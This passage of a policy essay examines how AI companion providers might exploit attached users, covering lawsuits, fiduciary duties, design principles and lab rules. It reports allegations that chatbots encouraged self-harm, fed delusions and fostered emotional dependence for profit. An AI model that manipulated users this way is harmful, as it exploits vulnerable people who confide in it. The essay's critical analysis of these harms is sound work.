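Lawsuits could establish what a provider knew and earned, because they can force it to hand over internal records. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her teenage son's suicide, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. But the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits, as Figueroa notes.

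Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. The state alleges that the company put profit ahead of children's safety, and that its chatbots exposed minors to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. In its defence, the company has pointed to its decision in late 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot fed some users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped people towards suicide and violence or did too little to discourage them. OpenAI replied, according to the article, that it has built "industry-leading age-specific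 protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

The states' allegations mostly concern deception and harm, and proving all of them would not establish exploitation. The phrase "profit over safety" is too broad to establish it, since it could also describe a manufacturer that saved money on brakes. The states would need to trace revenue to the vulnerable users, for example by showing that a company kept a feature because distressed teenagers used it most.

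Regulators have been able to impose fines more easily under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's regulator ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had no way of checking their ages. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million. It could act without showing that anyone had been overcharged or manipulated, so the fine isn't evidence of either.

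### Duties of loyalty and care

Doctors, lawyers and trustees have fiduciary duties to the people who depend on them. They must act competently and loyally, which includes not using their position to profit at the other person's expense. Some scholars want AI providers to have similar duties. These would cover unfair terms without requiring a regulator to set prices. A loyal provider could charge for a companion, as a lawyer charges for advice, but it couldn't use what a man told his companion in confidence to work out that he would pay $104.

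Lange argues that the duties apply even more strongly to companion providers because their design has helped to make users vulnerable, whereas a doctor takes responsibility for an illness she didn't cause. He compares the provider to a financial advisory firm that writes scripts to win clients' trust. The firm can't escape its obligations by disclaiming them in a contract, and he thinks a companion provider can't escape its own through its terms of service.

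Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, are more cautious. They argue that the reasons behind the rules for doctors and therapists plausibly apply to AI developers once people rely on an assistant for things they need to live well, but they don't claim that the rules themselves apply directly. One of their examples is a blind user who decides not to register for a programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does this. If the developer then drops the feature, he has lost both the assistant's help and the programme's.

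The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to such proposals in 2019, when they criticised the idea of making social media companies fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that directors also owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose income depends on holding people's attention can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. The objection is strongest for companions that carry advertising or charge by the message, and much weaker for those with a flat subscription, whose providers don't earn more when users chat for longer. If a duty of loyalty forced some companies to change how they charge, that might be a point in its favour.

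Another drawback of a broad duty to look after users' interests is that it gives the provider a reason to watch them closely and decide what is good for them. The duty should probably be narrower for someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet, and grow with any reliance that the provider has encouraged or knows about.

### Lange's three design principles

Lange proposes three principles for providers that can rewrite an AI companion from outside the relationship. He thinks these principles would reduce the problem but not remove it.

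The first is commitment calibration, which means a provider shouldn't let a companion make promises the provider won't keep. If the companion tells people it will always be there, the provider should either be willing to keep it running or change what the companion says.

The second separates the provider's commercial interests from its power over the companion. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, notice to users about those updates, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. The third, continuity assurance, applies when a provider can't guarantee that a companion will last. The provider should then avoid implying that it will, or offer users help with the transition, a copy of their history, and a period in which they can opt out of personality changes.

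The second and third principles would have helped the widow most. A reviewer with no stake in the revenue would presumably have asked why bereaved customers should pay twenty times as much when costs hadn't changed. Notice would have given her time, but that would have been of little use without another provider to move to. A copy of her conversations would be far more useful if another company could run the same character from it. None of the principles limits the price directly, so a provider could follow all three and still charge too much from the first day.

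Lange proposes that if providers of general assistants can foresee people using them for company, they should either design the assistants to draw back when this happens or accept the obligations that come with allowing it. But an assistant that draws back could turn cold on someone in the middle of a bad night.

Figueroa proposes a stricter rule for advertising: a ban on undisclosed promotion in companion conversations, because people there reasonably think they are confiding in someone and don't expect a sales pitch. The loss in any one conversation may be trivial, but he argues that undisclosed promotion across millions of them changes the medium. The ban would cover a companion that recommends a mattress as part of a secret paid promotion. It wouldn't stop a companion from openly asking for a necklace. Preventing that would require a rule on selling to emotionally attached users that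 applies whether or not the sale is disclosed.

### Standards for appropriate relationships

Manzini and colleagues deliberately set a minimal standard. They call a relationship with an assistant appropriate if it isn't inappropriate, and leave people free to decide what else they want from it. They base their standards on the values of benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

The standards on autonomy come closest to addressing exploitation. Developers shouldn't design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having an assistant say it missed the user. They should also test for unintended dependence and reduce it where they find it. They should seek users' agreement as the relationship develops, because nobody can foresee on the first day how a year of conversations will affect the user. Manzini and colleagues suggest learning from therapists, who are friendly but keep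 some emotional distance.

Care requires developers to protect people when discontinuing a service, and to involve users in design. Developers should also stay out of a market unless they have the expertise to meet the needs they claim to meet. By this standard, a company that advertises relief from loneliness would need to employ or consult people with expertise in loneliness.

A provider that tests for dependence can use the results to protect its most dependent users, but it could also use them to overcharge those users, a risk that Manzini and colleagues don't discuss. The results should go to the people responsible for safety and not to those who set prices, which is a practical use for Lange's second principle.

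*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, shows what part of such a test could look like. In some of its prompts, users thank an assistant for always being available, imagine receiving a gift from it, or treat it as a therapist. The model's replies can show whether it encourages attachment, but single prompts can't reproduce what happens after months of conversation.

### The laboratories' own rules

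Some laboratories have published rules on engagement and reliance. The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 says the model should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other support. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting users' real-world ties. The section discourages replies that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

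The test of reflection is good, and it resembles Christman's question about whether someone would have resisted the process that formed his preference. But it is hard to apply during a conversation, because a model can't easily infer whether a man who talks to it every night would approve of the habit if he thought about it.

When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it reported that the new version met the company's standards in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new version's answers with GPT-4o's found 42% fewer undesirable ones. The improvement looks large, but OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations. People had been using the version that scored 50% for two months.

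These rules and tests cover what a model says, but not what the company charges, which users bring in the most money, or whether anyone uses signs of attachment to decide whom to offer an upgrade. A provider that wanted to show it doesn't exploit its users could publish what its most attached users pay compared with everyone else, and what they get for the difference.
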